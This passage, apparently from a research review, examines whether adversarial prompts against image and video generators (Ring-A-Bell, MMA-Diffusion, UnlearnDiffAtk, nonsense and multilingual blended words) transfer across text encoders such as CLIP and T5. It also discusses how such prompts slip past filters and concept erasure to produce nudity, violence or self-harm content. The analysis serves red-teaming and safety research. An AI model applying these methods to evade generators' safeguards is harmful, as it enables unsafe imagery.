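Two experiments would test this view. The first would train copies of one generator with different encoders, and the second would pair one frozen encoder with two generators that share neither weights nor training data. If attacks depend on the encoder, prompts should transfer in the second experiment and fail in the first. Researchers could also test the view without training new models by comparing individual prompts instead of averages. For each attack prompt, they could measure how close its embedding is to the target and whether the prompt works on a second existing model. Prompts with closer embeddings should succeed more often, and closeness measured in an unrelated encoder should predict success less well.

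### Predictions for video models with newer encoders

The view predicts which pairs of video models should share attacks. The table groups models on the assumption that they compute identical embeddings from the same text.

| Encoder used to find the prompt | Where the prompt should also work | Where a shared encoder gives no reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular CLIP encoder | older video models with that same CLIP | Wan, CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
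| T5-XXL | first Open-Sora, Mochi 1, LTX-Video | Wan, ModelScope, HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
| umT5 | Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2, SkyReels-V2, LongCat-Video | CogVideoX, LTX-Video, HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with a fixed instruction | models with the same instruction | the T5 and umT5 models |

The umT5 group offers the most useful comparisons. LongCat-Video comes from another company, Meituan, so transfer to it from Wan would be better evidence than transfer within the Wan family. The T5-XXL row also implies that attacks transfer between image and video models. Prompts found for the T5 encoder of an image model such as Flux should have some effect on LTX-Video, although Flux also uses a CLIP summary of the prompt and LTX-Video does not.

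Adapting the three attacks to T5 takes more than swapping the encoder, because T5 has no trained summary vector. An attack has to match a whole sequence of token vectors, or average them into a summary that the generator never uses. An extra word near the start of a prompt moves every later word to a new position, so two prompts can mean the same thing and still be far apart when a search compares them position by position. The factorization argument implies that a close match will carry over, but it doesn't cover how hard it is to find one.

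Two developers who use the same multimodal language model weights but put different instructions before the prompt have, in effect, different encoders. On the original HunyuanVideo, a prompt matched under CLIP controls only the summary vector.

Researchers can test the same predictions harmlessly with ordinary sentences. If the T5 encoder causes the pronoun errors that Tong and colleagues found in DeepFloyd, sentences with ambiguous pronouns should also produce wrong videos on Mochi 1 and LTX-Video, and affect ModelScope less. For attacks, researchers can compare LongCat-Video, which shares Wan's umT5 encoder, with HunyuanVideo 1.5, which does not. If prompts found on umT5 beat plain requests by as much on HunyuanVideo 1.5 as on LongCat-Video, sharing an encoder would have added nothing to the attacks' transfer.

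## Why nonsense words can carry meaning to an encoder

Searches that use a text encoder often produce nonsense strings, from which an image generator may still draw a recognisable object. A string that gets its meaning from pieces of real words may also work on another model, because that model's encoder could recognise the same pieces. But if the meaning depends on how one tokenizer splits the letters, the string should lose it on a model with a different tokenizer.

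### How tokenizers split an invented word

A tokenizer has no single entry for a made-up word, so it splits the word into shorter entries from its vocabulary. Because the vocabulary usually includes single characters or bytes, the tokenizer can split almost any string this way, and the encoder cannot reject nonsense.

CLIP and most language models use byte-pair encoding, which Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) describe in *Adversarial Tokenization*. The vocabulary starts with single characters. A program then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring entries in a body of text, merges them into a new entry, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The tokenizer splits a new word into characters, then applies the same merges in the same order. T5 instead uses a unigram model, which gives each vocabulary entry a probability and picks the split whose probabilities have the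 highest product.

The following example uses the invented word "parasolet" and three toy vocabularies that follow these methods. The vocabularies are far smaller than the real ones, and the real tokenizers may split the word differently.

The CLIP-style vocabulary has the merges p+a, r+a, s+o, so+l, e+t, pa+ra and para+sol, in that order. They join the letters of "parasolet" into "pa ra sol et", then "para sol et", and finally "parasol et". The language-model vocabulary comes from different text. Its merges are a+r, l+e, le+t, a+s, p+ar and as+o, which join the same letters into "par aso let". In the T5-style vocabulary, "para" has a probability of 0.002, "sol" 0.001, "et" 0.01, "so" 0.003 and "let" 0.002. The split "para sol et" scores 0.002 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and "para so let" scores 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the tokenizer uses "para sol et".

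| Toy tokenizer | Fragments of "parasolet" | What they might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP style | parasol, et | a sunshade |
| T5 style | para, sol, et | a parachute, the sun |
| Language-model style | par, aso, let | no obvious object |

Real tokenizers also split words differently from one another because their developers used different texts, rules and vocabulary sizes. Many language-model tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so the same word can split differently at the start of a prompt than in the middle.

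Tokenizers cut real words in odd places too. Llama 3's splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", as Geh and colleagues show. Misspellings can do more damage. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) altered Stable Diffusion prompts with typos, look-alike letters and sound-alike spellings. A few changes could often shift the images away from the original prompt.

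### How fragments acquire a joint meaning

The encoder looks up a starting vector for each fragment. This vector reflects all the contexts where the fragment appeared during training, so the vector for "sol" combines its uses in words like "solar", "console" and "solution". The attention layers then mix information between the fragments and the rest of the prompt.

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) traced which tokens carry a word's meaning after encoding. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the output vectors of chosen tokens, replaced the rest with padding vectors, and generated an image from the result. For example, "pelican" splits into "pe", "lic" and "an". The vector at "lic" was enough to produce a pelican, but those at "pe" and "an" were not. The team tested 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives on Flux, whose main encoder is T5. In 89 percent of cases at least one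 token could produce the item alone, and usually only one or two could. When the other tokens were removed, 98 percent of the correct images stayed correct, and the share of faulty images fell from 16.5 to 13 percent.

If nonsense behaves in the same way, a made-up word needs only one position whose output vector resembles that of a real object to carry meaning. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this, because they left out rare words and misspellings. Their results also suggest that a fragment's spelling is a poor guide to whether it carries the word's meaning. In "T-shirt", the letter "T" alone could produce the garment, and a fragment's similarity in spelling to the whole word was only moderately related to whether it carried the meaning.

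The position that carries a word's meaning also depends on the encoder. CLIP and Gemma, the language model that encodes prompts for the image model SANA, pass information only forward. In both, only the last fragment of a word can stand for the whole, although CLIP concentrates most of the meaning in its summary of the prompt. T5 passes information both ways and may place the meaning at any fragment. An invented word whose final fragment matters on CLIP may therefore depend on a different fragment on T5, even if both tokenizers split it the same way.

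A string's embedding can carry a real word's meaning without matching that word's embedding exactly. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) mixed the embeddings of two nouns in varying proportions and gave the mixtures to Stable Diffusion v1.4. They tested 1,000 random pairs, with ten images each, and counted a noun as present if a CLIP score detected it in at least two images. A noun was present in about 30 percent of cases when it made up 20 percent of the mixture, in just over 70 percent when it made up 40 percent, and in more than 90 percent when it made up half. For 62 percent of the equal mixtures, at least two images showed both objects.

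This generator therefore produces a given object from a fairly wide region of embeddings. But the embedding of a nonsense string may not lie on a straight line between those of two real words, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how close it has to be to a real word's embedding.

### The dispute over DALL-E 2's hidden vocabulary

In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), Daras and Dimakis claimed that OpenAI's image generator had developed its own vocabulary. DALL-E 2 tended to draw gibberish when a prompt called for written words, and some of this gibberish produced pictures of a consistent subject when used as a prompt. One two-word phrase produced birds fairly reliably. A longer phrase produced bugs or pests in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. A sentence that combined the two phrases sometimes produced images of birds eating bugs.

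The two researchers reported that working phrases were hard to find, that many others gave random images, and that the bird phrase sometimes gave flying insects when they asked for a particular style. They could use DALL-E 2 only through its public interface, so they could not inspect embeddings. They conjectured that the phrases were adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, with vectors close to those of real words such as "bird". They also asked whether Imagen, a Google image model that uses a language model instead of CLIP, would have a similar vocabulary.

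According to The Independent, Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, objected that words in a real language should keep their meaning in more complex prompts. When he added "3D render" to the bug phrase, the images showed sea creatures and rocks, according to VICE's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*. His best guess was that the results came from random chance, or possibly that the bird phrase looked like a scientific name.

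The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* identified a possible source of the resemblance in the first word of the bird phrase, which looks like Apodidae, the scientific name of the swift family. DALL-E 2 splits words into byte-pair fragments, which could explain how the likeness affects the image. The article treated this explanation as incomplete because removing single characters changed the images in specific ways and the gibberish words did not reliably combine. It also noted that DALL-E 2 draws something for any input and that people choose which results to share, so with enough attempts, some gibberish will produce a striking picture by luck.

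Hilton's test is reasonable, but real words sometimes fail it too. Kaplan and colleagues found that in the prompt "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a pool table. They detected some influence of one item on another in 11 percent of the pairs they examined, all from ordinary prompts. A fairer test would add the same style words to real and invented nouns and count how often each kind keeps its meaning. Both sides of the 2022 exchange relied on individual examples. Those examples make a full language unlikely, but the bird phrase was consistent enough that chance alone is a weak explanation.

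### Words built on purpose

Nonsense words can be built from parts with known meanings, rather than found by searching for gibberish that happens to work. Millière (2022) built them in two ways in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. Macaronic words join pieces of words for the same thing in several languages, such as parts of the French "parapluie", the Spanish "paraguas" and the Italian "ombrello" for an umbrella. Evocative words broadly resemble existing words, as when an invented name with a Latin ending suggests an animal species.

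Millière tried such words on DALL-E 2 and on DALL-E mini, a smaller open model with a different tokenizer, and reported both successes and failures. The successes show that a person can make a working nonsense word without access to the encoder. The study gives selected examples but no success rates, so it doesn't show which kind of word is more likely to keep working when the tokenizer changes. Millière also attributed the hidden vocabulary to fragments that the gibberish shares with real words. If that explanation is correct, the bird phrase is an accidental example of the same effect.

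Attackers can use both kinds of nonsense. *SneakyPrompt* (2023) reports that strings that aren't in any dictionary can replace words that a filter would block in prompts for image models. *MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used blends from several languages to get past image models' filters and concept erasure.

The most carefully controlled evidence on evocative words comes from a harmless psychological effect, in which most people match the name "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) built 648 three-syllable nonsense words, half from letters with sharp associations and half from letters with round ones. They used Stable Diffusion to generate an object for each word, then used CLIP to score whether the images were closer to adjectives like "jagged" or like "plump". For a random pair of one sharp and one round word,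 this score ranked the two correctly 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. CLIP's text embeddings alone gave 77 percent, so the association exists before image generation begins.

People found the link between nonsense words and images harder to see. Participants matched images to "kiki" and "bouba" correctly 73 percent of the time, but only 55 percent of the time for other pairs of nonsense words.

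The effect is not limited to CLIP. DeepFloyd, the image model with a T5 encoder, scored 63 percent on the same test, and Kandinsky, which uses a multilingual version of CLIP, scored 59. These lower figures are weak evidence of a difference between encoders, because Alper and Averbuch-Elor averaged 50 images per word for Stable Diffusion but made only one per word for the other two. Another test ranked adjectives by their similarity to the two groups of nonsense words, averaging over all the words, which cancels much of the noise. DeepFloyd scored 98 percent on this test and Stable Diffusion 97.

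Of four encoders trained only on text, the two larger ones scored 76 and 74 percent, close to CLIP, and the two smaller ones scored near chance. None of the four was T5. The experiment does not show whether the association is with individual letters or with the fragments a tokenizer makes of them. An association with round shapes is also much less specific than one with a bird or an umbrella.

### What should happen under another tokenizer

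These explanations differ in what they predict when someone takes a word that works on one encoder and tries it on another.

| Where the meaning comes from | Prediction for a different tokenizer | Evidence from image models |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments specific to one tokenizer | The word fails unless the new tokenizer keeps the fragments that matter | No direct test of invented words |
| Roots of real words | The word often works if the new encoder has learned those languages | Successes and failures in Millière's examples |
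| General look or sound | A vague association persists | Similar effects with CLIP and T5 in Alper and Averbuch-Elor |
| Chance closeness in one embedding space | The word fails | Only the conjecture about DALL-E 2 |

The prediction for fragments is less certain than the toy example suggests, because an encoder may recover a word from unfamiliar pieces. Geh and colleagues tested three language models on 15 multiple-choice questions, changing how the text was split into tokens but not the text itself. Accuracy fell gradually as the splits differed more from the standard one. The models had trained only on standard splits, yet they recovered much of the meaning. A language-model encoder that receives "par aso let" might therefore still connect it with a parasol.

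Typing errors show the limits of this ability. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger language models lost less accuracy than smaller ones as errors accumulated. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families and found noticeable losses in both small and large ones. Both studies used text tasks, in which a model can use many layers and the surrounding sentences to work out a misspelled word. An image or video generator receives only the encoder's vectors, and neither study checked whether those vectors still led to the right picture.

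Moving the token boundaries would also be a good way to test invented words on video models. A researcher could give the encoder of LTX-Video or Wan the same word split in two different ways and generate both videos from the same noise. The letters, the encoder's weights and the generator would be identical, so only the split could cause a different object to appear. If both splits produced the same object, the word's meaning would not depend on one set of fragments, and the word would be more likely to keep that meaning under a different tokenizer.

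Words blended from several languages could carry more or less meaning to umT5 than to T5. Because of its balanced multilingual training, umT5 should represent Spanish or Italian roots better than T5, which learned mainly from English. Google included some German, French and Romanian text when it built T5's vocabulary, so T5 may have suitable fragments for a blend without having learned much about what they mean. However, umT5 tends to split Latin-script words into shorter fragments, which many unrelated words may share.

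Wan's generator learned from Chinese and English captions, so a Spanish root helps only if umT5 gives it a vector close to that of the Chinese or English word, as a translated prompt would also require. The fairest test would compare blends with scrambled versions of the same letters, on models that use CLIP, T5, umT5 and Qwen2.5-VL. If roots matter, the blends should do better on all four. The gap should be widest on umT5 only if its coverage of more languages outweighs the effect of its shorter fragments.

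The closest evidence on multilingual encoders is also about shapes. Alper and Averbuch-Elor put their nonsense words into Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian prompts for Kandinsky, and the sharp and round words still differed, with scores between 60 and 73 percent. The nonsense words did not contain roots from those languages, so the experiment does not test blends.

A brief search found no study that tests the meaning of made-up words on a video model with a T5, umT5 or language-model encoder. Some experiments insert words or characters into ordinary video prompts, but they don't test this. Results from image models suggest that a nonsense word's meaning depends on the tokenizer and that blends of real roots keep their meaning when the encoder changes, but both claims are still predictions for current video models.

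## The view that stronger language encoders blunt token-level attacks

Odd strings that carry meaning in CLIP may carry less in an encoder trained on language. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* about Flux, an image model that takes its per-token text vectors from T5. They ran attacks developed for Stable Diffusion on Flux and found that those built on word meanings lost much of their effect. They argue that CLIP represents the meaning of individual words, while T5 represents the meaning of the whole sentence. If so, pushing a prompt's embedding toward one word's meaning would do little in T5.

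If this view is right, T5-family encoders already give Wan, LTX-Video and many other video models some protection against token-level attacks. For it to hold, prompts found with CLIP would have to fail on T5, and effective prompts would also have to be hard to find when the attacker searches with T5 itself.

### Words near a concept's direction

The argument applies mainly to Ring-A-Bell, the attack that adds a concept's direction to a prompt's embedding and searches for text that matches the result. Jiang and colleagues took 50 sentence pairs from the original Ring-A-Bell study, computed the direction for nudity in both CLIP and T5, and looked for the closest words in each encoder's vocabulary. The five closest in CLIP's were all words for naked or partly undressed people, while the five closest in T5's were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline".

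In *EraseAnything++*, an overlapping team (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a simpler version of the test. They compared T5's vector for the single word "nude" with the whole T5 vocabulary. The three closest entries were "lean", "deer" and "girl", whereas three chatbots gave sensible synonyms. The team did not run the same comparison with CLIP.

The meaning of these lists depends on which vectors the researchers compared. A direction computed from whole sentences normally comes from the encoder's last layer. If the vocabulary vectors were the ones the encoder looks up before its first layer, the comparison would mix two spaces whose axes don't necessarily match.

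This can go wrong in an imaginary encoder that represents each word with two numbers. Its layers rotate every starting vector (a, b) by a quarter turn to the output (−b, a), which loses no information. The direction from "cloud" to "kite" in the output is (0, 1) − (−1, 0) = (1, 1).

| Word | Starting vector | Similarity to (1, 1) | Output vector | Similarity to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kite | (1, 0) | 0.71 | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
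| cloud | (0, 1) | 0.71 | (−1, 0) | −0.71 |
| matter | (1, 1) | 1.00 | (−1, 1) | 0.00 |

Among the output vectors, "kite" is closest to the kite direction, but among the starting vectors, "matter" is closest and "kite" is no closer than "cloud". A generator trained on the outputs would still draw kites well.

Jiang and colleagues do not say which layers they used. In their appendix on the two encoders, they argue only from training, noting that T5 learned from text alone while CLIP learned to match captions with images. A mismatch between layers is therefore possible. One reason to doubt it is that the list for CLIP makes sense, so if they treated both encoders alike, the mismatch must have harmed T5 much more than CLIP.

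CLIP may simply have been easier to test. T5 has no trained summary vector, so a tester must average its output sequence or pick one position to get a single vector. Averaging over a padded sequence could obscure the few positions that differ between the paired sentences.

The choice of concept also puts T5 at a disadvantage. When Google assembled T5's training text, it removed web pages containing any word from a list of offensive terms, including words for nudity. T5 therefore had little chance to learn how those words relate to one another. Repeating the test with "kite" or "umbrella" would show whether T5 handles all such directions badly or only those for words that Google filtered out.

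Even a correctly computed list of words ranked by cosine similarity would be weak evidence of what Flux can do with T5's vectors. The generator multiplies the vectors by weights learned in training, and those weights can pick out a pattern that contributes little to the overall similarity. A more direct test would add the kite direction to T5's output for "a field under a blue sky" and pass the result to the generator. If a kite appeared, T5 would have a usable kite direction, and an attacker's remaining difficulty would be finding text that produces it.

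### Word order and sentence meaning

Jiang and colleagues also shuffled the words of the prompt "A red car driving on a beautiful mountain highway" and generated images from the same starting noise. Flux still drew a red car on a mountain highway. They concluded that Flux is largely insensitive to word order and took this as support for their account, in which T5 attends to the prompt's overall meaning.

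The result fits that account poorly. A sentence's meaning depends on word order, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" describe different scenes. An encoder that passed on only a list of the words would also have led to the red car. T5 learned by repairing damaged text, so it may instead have recovered the original sentence from the jumble. This prompt can't separate the two explanations because its words suggest only one likely scene, in which the car is on the highway.

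A fairer test would use prompts whose words describe a different scene when reordered, such as "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog." If Flux draws the right scene for each, its output depends on word order. If it draws the same scene for both, it relies more on individual words than on sentence structure, which word-based attacks should be able to exploit.

Other results from Flux suggest that individual words keep much of their own meaning. Fan and colleagues zeroed the image's attention to the position of the word "soccer", and soccer disappeared from the image. If T5 had spread the meaning evenly over the sentence, removing attention to one position would have left most of it intact. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that a single token's vector can usually produce a noun on Flux.

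Misspellings defeated this simple form of erasure. When Fan and colleagues added letters to the target word, the tokenizer split it differently, the edit no longer covered the right positions, and Flux generated the concept again. This token-level change worked because Flux's T5 encoder still captured the meaning of the misspelled word. An encoder that handles corrupted text well can therefore make some attacks easier.

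Both encoders also mix words with their context, but CLIP uses only the preceding words, while T5 uses the words on both sides. A T5 vector at "field" may therefore carry some information about a kite mentioned later in the sentence. A word's influence reaches further in T5, but this doesn't mean that T5 replaces word meanings with sentence meanings.

The training objectives do not clearly support the labels either. CLIP's loss compares one vector for the entire caption with one vector for the image, which is arguably the more sentence-level task. T5 is trained to restore missing words, so it needs precise information at each position. Ring-A-Bell may be awkward to use with T5 only because T5 lacks a summary vector in which a concept has one direction.

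### Success rates on unmodified Flux

The success rates are better evidence than the word lists because they also depend on the generator. Jiang and colleagues used 109 prompts associated with nudity and 235 associated with violence from I2P, a collection of user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. One classifier checked the images for nudity and another for violence. The table gives the results on Flux before concept erasure.

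| Prompts given to unmodified Flux | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, no attack | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 40.4% | 75.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell Union | 65.1% | 81.7% |
| Prompts optimized directly on the tested model | 100% | 87.2% |

Nothing has been erased here, so the attack has no defence to overcome. The rates measure how well the altered prompts convey the concept to Flux compared with the originals. For nudity, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 44 of 109 prompts, compared with 48 without an attack, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the altered prompts evidently still conveyed the concept to Flux.

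For violence, Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate by about ten percentage points, from 154 successful prompts to 178. This increase is harder to attribute to chance, and it is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' statement that the attack fails on Flux. It is still much smaller than the 36-point gain that the original Ring-A-Bell study measured on Stable Diffusion for violent and other inappropriate content. The two experiments used different sets of prompts, but the difference is large enough that the attack probably is less effective on Flux.

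The name "Union" suggests that a prompt counts as a success if any of several versions of the attack works, as in some related methods. If two independent attempts each succeeded 44 percent of the time, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.56² = 69 percent of the time, more than the 65.1 percent in the table. Attempts on the same request are not independent, so this calculation is only a guide, but it shows why the original prompts should get the same number of attempts.

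Repeated attempts could also account for much of the attack's gain on harmless concepts. EraseAnything, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, had removed everyday things such as cars, cats and shoes from one version of Flux. On that version, Ring-A-Bell Union raised the rate at which a CLIP classifier recognised the removed concept from 25.4 to 56.8 percent. On a version edited with Concept Ablation, the rate rose from 49.3 to 68.3 percent. These gains suggest that the attack can convey ordinary objects to a model with T5, but three independent attempts at the original 25.4 percent rate would succeed at least once about 58 percent of the time.

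### Why failed transfer is not robustness

Jiang and colleagues do not describe re-optimizing Ring-A-Bell for T5. They state that all baselines follow the official implementations, and the original attack searches with CLIP ViT-L/14. The Ring-A-Bell rows therefore most likely show how Flux responds to prompts designed for CLIP. Flux contains CLIP ViT-L/14 but uses it only for the pooled vector.

Two different quantities are at stake. Write s_B(q) for how often prompt q succeeds on model B, and let Q be all the prompts an attacker is allowed to try. If q_A is the best prompt the attacker found on model A, then

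s_B(q_A) ≤ max s_B(q), taken over all q in Q.

The left side measures transfer, and the right side measures how vulnerable B is to an attacker who searches for prompts on B itself, which is low for a robust model. The right side can be high even when the left is low, because a prompt chosen for A may work poorly on B while some other prompt works very well.

UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses gradients from the image model to search for a prompt, reached 100 percent for nudity when optimized directly on Flux, compared with 40.4 percent for Ring-A-Bell. Its prompts still had to pass through Flux's text encoders, so the encoders did not block an attack optimized on Flux itself. T5 is the more likely route for the attack, because Jiang and colleagues also report that optimizing CLIP's embeddings inside Flux had a negligible effect on the images.

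The 100 percent figure is probably too high. On Flux's faster "schnell" version, Jiang and colleagues found that this method often produced distorted images that the detector still flagged as nude, though such images do not restore the concept. Even so, the true rate would fall below that of the original prompts only if more than half of the 109 successes were false.

Direct optimization also uses the generator, so some of its advantage may come from exploiting the denoising network rather than from finding better text for T5. A cleaner test of the encoder would run the same search method for the same number of steps with CLIP and with T5, then try both sets of prompts on Flux. If the T5 prompts worked much better, Ring-A-Bell's poor result would be a failure of transfer. There would be evidence that T5 is robust only if both sets failed and longer or different searches failed too.

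Abad Rocamora and colleagues came closer to this kind of test with CLIP, because they searched for attacks using the target's own encoders. They also compared ordinary encoders with ones trained to resist character changes. Reusing old attack prompts would have shown only whether those prompts still worked.

A separate argument for T5 is that attacking it takes more computation. Jiang and colleagues note that T5's output can have nearly 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's, and that optimizing one prompt directly on Flux can take more than 20 minutes. They attribute the long run time partly to computing gradients over tens of thousands of vocabulary entries. But T5's vocabulary is smaller than CLIP's, so that part of the search should take less computation. Much of the time probably goes into running Flux's 12-billion-parameter generator, which an embedding-space attack never runs.

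A slow search can deter an attacker who wants thousands of prompts, but it does little against one who needs a single prompt, or who finds prompts once and shares them. T5's weights are public, so an attacker can search with T5 directly instead of hoping that a prompt made for CLIP will transfer.

### Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5

A comparison across generations of Stable Diffusion seems at first to favour the language encoder. In *TEA*, a study of concept erasure in the text encoder, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested three published sets of attack prompts for nudity on models without any added protection. The sets come from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, and P4D optimizes prompts with gradients from the image model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only a CLIP text encoder, while 3.5-large and Flux also have T5-XXL. The first three columns of rates use NudeNet, a detector of exposed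 body parts, and the last uses LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that judges whether an image is unsafe.

| Attack prompts | SD 1.4 | SD 3.5-large | Flux | Flux, judged by LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 93.2% | 43.3% | 67.9% | 11.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.1% | 38.0% | 72.2% | 46.8% |
| P4D | 86.4% | 47.1% | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| Average | 92.6% | 42.8% | 66.2% | 26.3% |

The average attack success rate fell by more than half between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5-large. Prompts found with CLIP can still affect 3.5-large directly, because it keeps two CLIP encoders beside T5 and passes their token vectors to the generator. The view that T5 blunts these attacks therefore implies that T5's encoding of the prompt dilutes or contradicts CLIP's.

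Flux is a problem for this interpretation. It uses the same T5-XXL but receives only a pooled vector from CLIP, so the attacks should do even worse there. Instead, they averaged 66.2 percent, more than 20 points higher than on Stable Diffusion 3.5-large. Both models use T5, so it alone can't explain the difference. The models also differ in their generators, their training images and the way text enters the network.

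Training data could explain much of the drop on 3.5-large. Stability AI filtered sexual content out of Stable Diffusion 3's training images, according to the model's paper. A model trained on few such images may fail to produce one even when its encoder represents the request correctly. 3.5-large also uses a transformer instead of an older type of denoising network, has many more parameters, and was trained with a different objective.

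Farashah and colleagues measured how often ordinary user prompts succeed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not on 3.5-large, so the published figures don't show how much effect the attack prompts lost by moving to the new model. The attack prompts succeed 42.8 percent of the time on 3.5-large. If plain requests for nudity succeed 45 percent of the time on that model, the attack prompts have lost almost nothing, but if plain requests succeed 90 percent of the time, the attack prompts have lost more than half their effect.

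The models were not all tested on the same prompts, either. The Ring-A-Bell percentages are consistent with 107 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 79 on the other two models, and the P4D percentages with 272 and 121. Only the MMA-Diffusion percentages are consistent with the same number of prompts, 1,000, on every model. The example Ring-A-Bell prompts that Farashah and colleagues show for 3.5-large are also fluent English sentences, so a low success rate for prompts like these would not show whether T5 stops strange strings of tokens.

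That leaves MMA-Diffusion as the best row for testing the view, with a fall from 93.2 to 43.3 percent. Part of this fall would probably have happened even without T5. Yang and colleagues optimized their prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of 1.4 with the same CLIP encoder. With one image per prompt, the attack's success rate was a third lower on SDXL, whose encoders are both CLIP models, so moving to a newer generator can weaken the attack even without a language encoder.

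The measured success rate depends almost as much on the judge as on the model. On the same Flux images, the rate for MMA-Diffusion prompts was 67.9 percent with NudeNet and 11.5 percent with LlavaGuard. Farashah and colleagues examined images from Flux with their own protection added and found that NudeNet had flagged bare shoulders and midriffs on clothed people. They suggest that Flux's realistic skin makes such errors more common. If the same is true of Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, attacks on it succeed less often than the table shows, and the gap between it and version 1.4 is wider.

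LlavaGuard's results on Flux also give the view some support. The Ring-A-Bell prompts, at least some of which are fluent, succeeded 46.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.5 percent for MMA-Diffusion and 20.7 percent for P4D, sets that contain many odd strings. This is what one would expect if T5 follows sentences better than fragments. But the prompt sets describe different scenes, and Farashah and colleagues did not use LlavaGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the same difference might appear with CLIP alone.

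### Ring-A-Bell on video models

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-Bench*, ran Ring-A-Bell on video models that work from a starting image and a text prompt rather than from text alone. Their benchmark has 392 image-prompt pairs, and the model has to continue each image as the prompt directs. They tried the attack in two of the benchmark's ten categories, self-harm and misinformation. The categories average about 40 pairs each. GPT-4o scored how unsafe each video was, and a second model scored quality, mainly how well the video followed the prompt.

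The three open models in this test use different text encoders: CLIP in I2VGen-XL, T5 in CogVideoX and the multilingual mT5 in Open-Sora-Plan. Ma and colleagues also translated the original prompts into Chinese, a useful comparison because translation keeps the meaning but changes every token. Each cell gives the unsafety score followed by the quality score.

| Category and prompt | I2VGen-XL (CLIP) | CogVideoX (T5) | Open-Sora-Plan (mT5) |
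|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, original | 37.2 / 51.9 | 70.8 / 70.0 | 36.4 / 65.6 |
| Self-harm, Ring-A-Bell | 31.3 / 46.9 | 40.5 / 66.3 | 34.4 / 60.0 |
| Self-harm, Chinese | 28.8 / 46.3 | 32.0 / 60.6 | 37.7 / 67.5 |
| Misinformation, original | 9.2 / 35.0 | 30.6 / 53.8 | 20.6 / 51.3 |
| Misinformation, Ring-A-Bell | 12.0 / 36.3 | 15.9 / 28.8 | 13.6 / 40.0 |
| Misinformation, Chinese | 1.1 / 24.4 | 1.3 / 21.3 | 16.4 / 28.8 |

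Ring-A-Bell lowered both the unsafety score and video quality in five of the six comparisons. The largest losses were on CogVideoX, which uses T5, where unsafety fell by more than 40 percent for both self-harm and misinformation. On I2VGen-XL, which uses CLIP, it fell by 16 percent for self-harm and rose slightly for misinformation. This pattern fits the view that prompts made for CLIP lose their meaning in T5.

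Open-Sora-Plan is an exception to the pattern in the self-harm category. Its encoder also comes from the T5 line, yet its unsafety score fell only from 36.4 to 34.4. Its misinformation score fell by about a third. A two-point change means little with so few prompts and no published error ranges. Still, the result shows that T5-type encoders do not always stop this attack.

Ma and colleagues do not name the encoder they used to optimize the prompts. If it was CLIP, the experiment tests transfer to two language encoders, and only one shows a consistent loss. If they optimized separately for each model, the results instead measure how well the search works on each encoder.

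Ma and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation to Jiang and colleagues. They think the attack fails because current video models are poor at extracting meaning from text, and so can't follow the altered prompts, whereas Jiang and colleagues hold that it fails because T5 captures the meaning of whole sentences. The fall in quality fits Ma and colleagues' explanation better, because it shows that the altered prompts also made the videos follow the request less closely, as they would if the attack simply garbled the instruction.

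The Chinese prompts roughly show what happens when an encoder can't process the text. CogVideoX uses T5, whose vocabulary has no Chinese characters, and its unsafety score for self-harm fell from 70.8 to 32.0. The score for I2VGen-XL, whose CLIP encoder was trained mostly on English captions, fell to 28.8. Open-Sora-Plan, whose mT5 encoder was trained on Chinese, stayed at 37.7. The encoder's training clearly affects which text reaches the video model, at least in this category.

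The same figures show how much of the score the starting image can supply without a readable prompt. On I2VGen-XL, Ring-A-Bell scores 31.3 for self-harm, less than three points above the score with Chinese text, so the attack prompt may have added very little to the image's effect. Generating a video from each starting image with an empty prompt would give a proper baseline.

Fan and colleagues report one result for a video model working from text alone, Open-Sora 2.0, which uses T5. Before any concept erasure, the detector found nudity in 58.6 percent of frames for long, descriptive prompts and in 28.6 percent for a set labelled Ring-A-Bell, which they describe as short, stylized prompts for explicit artwork. The two sets differ in content and length, and there are no plain versions of the same requests to compare, so the gap can't be attributed to T5 responding better to natural sentences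 than to attack strings.

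## Whether better language understanding makes paraphrase attacks easier

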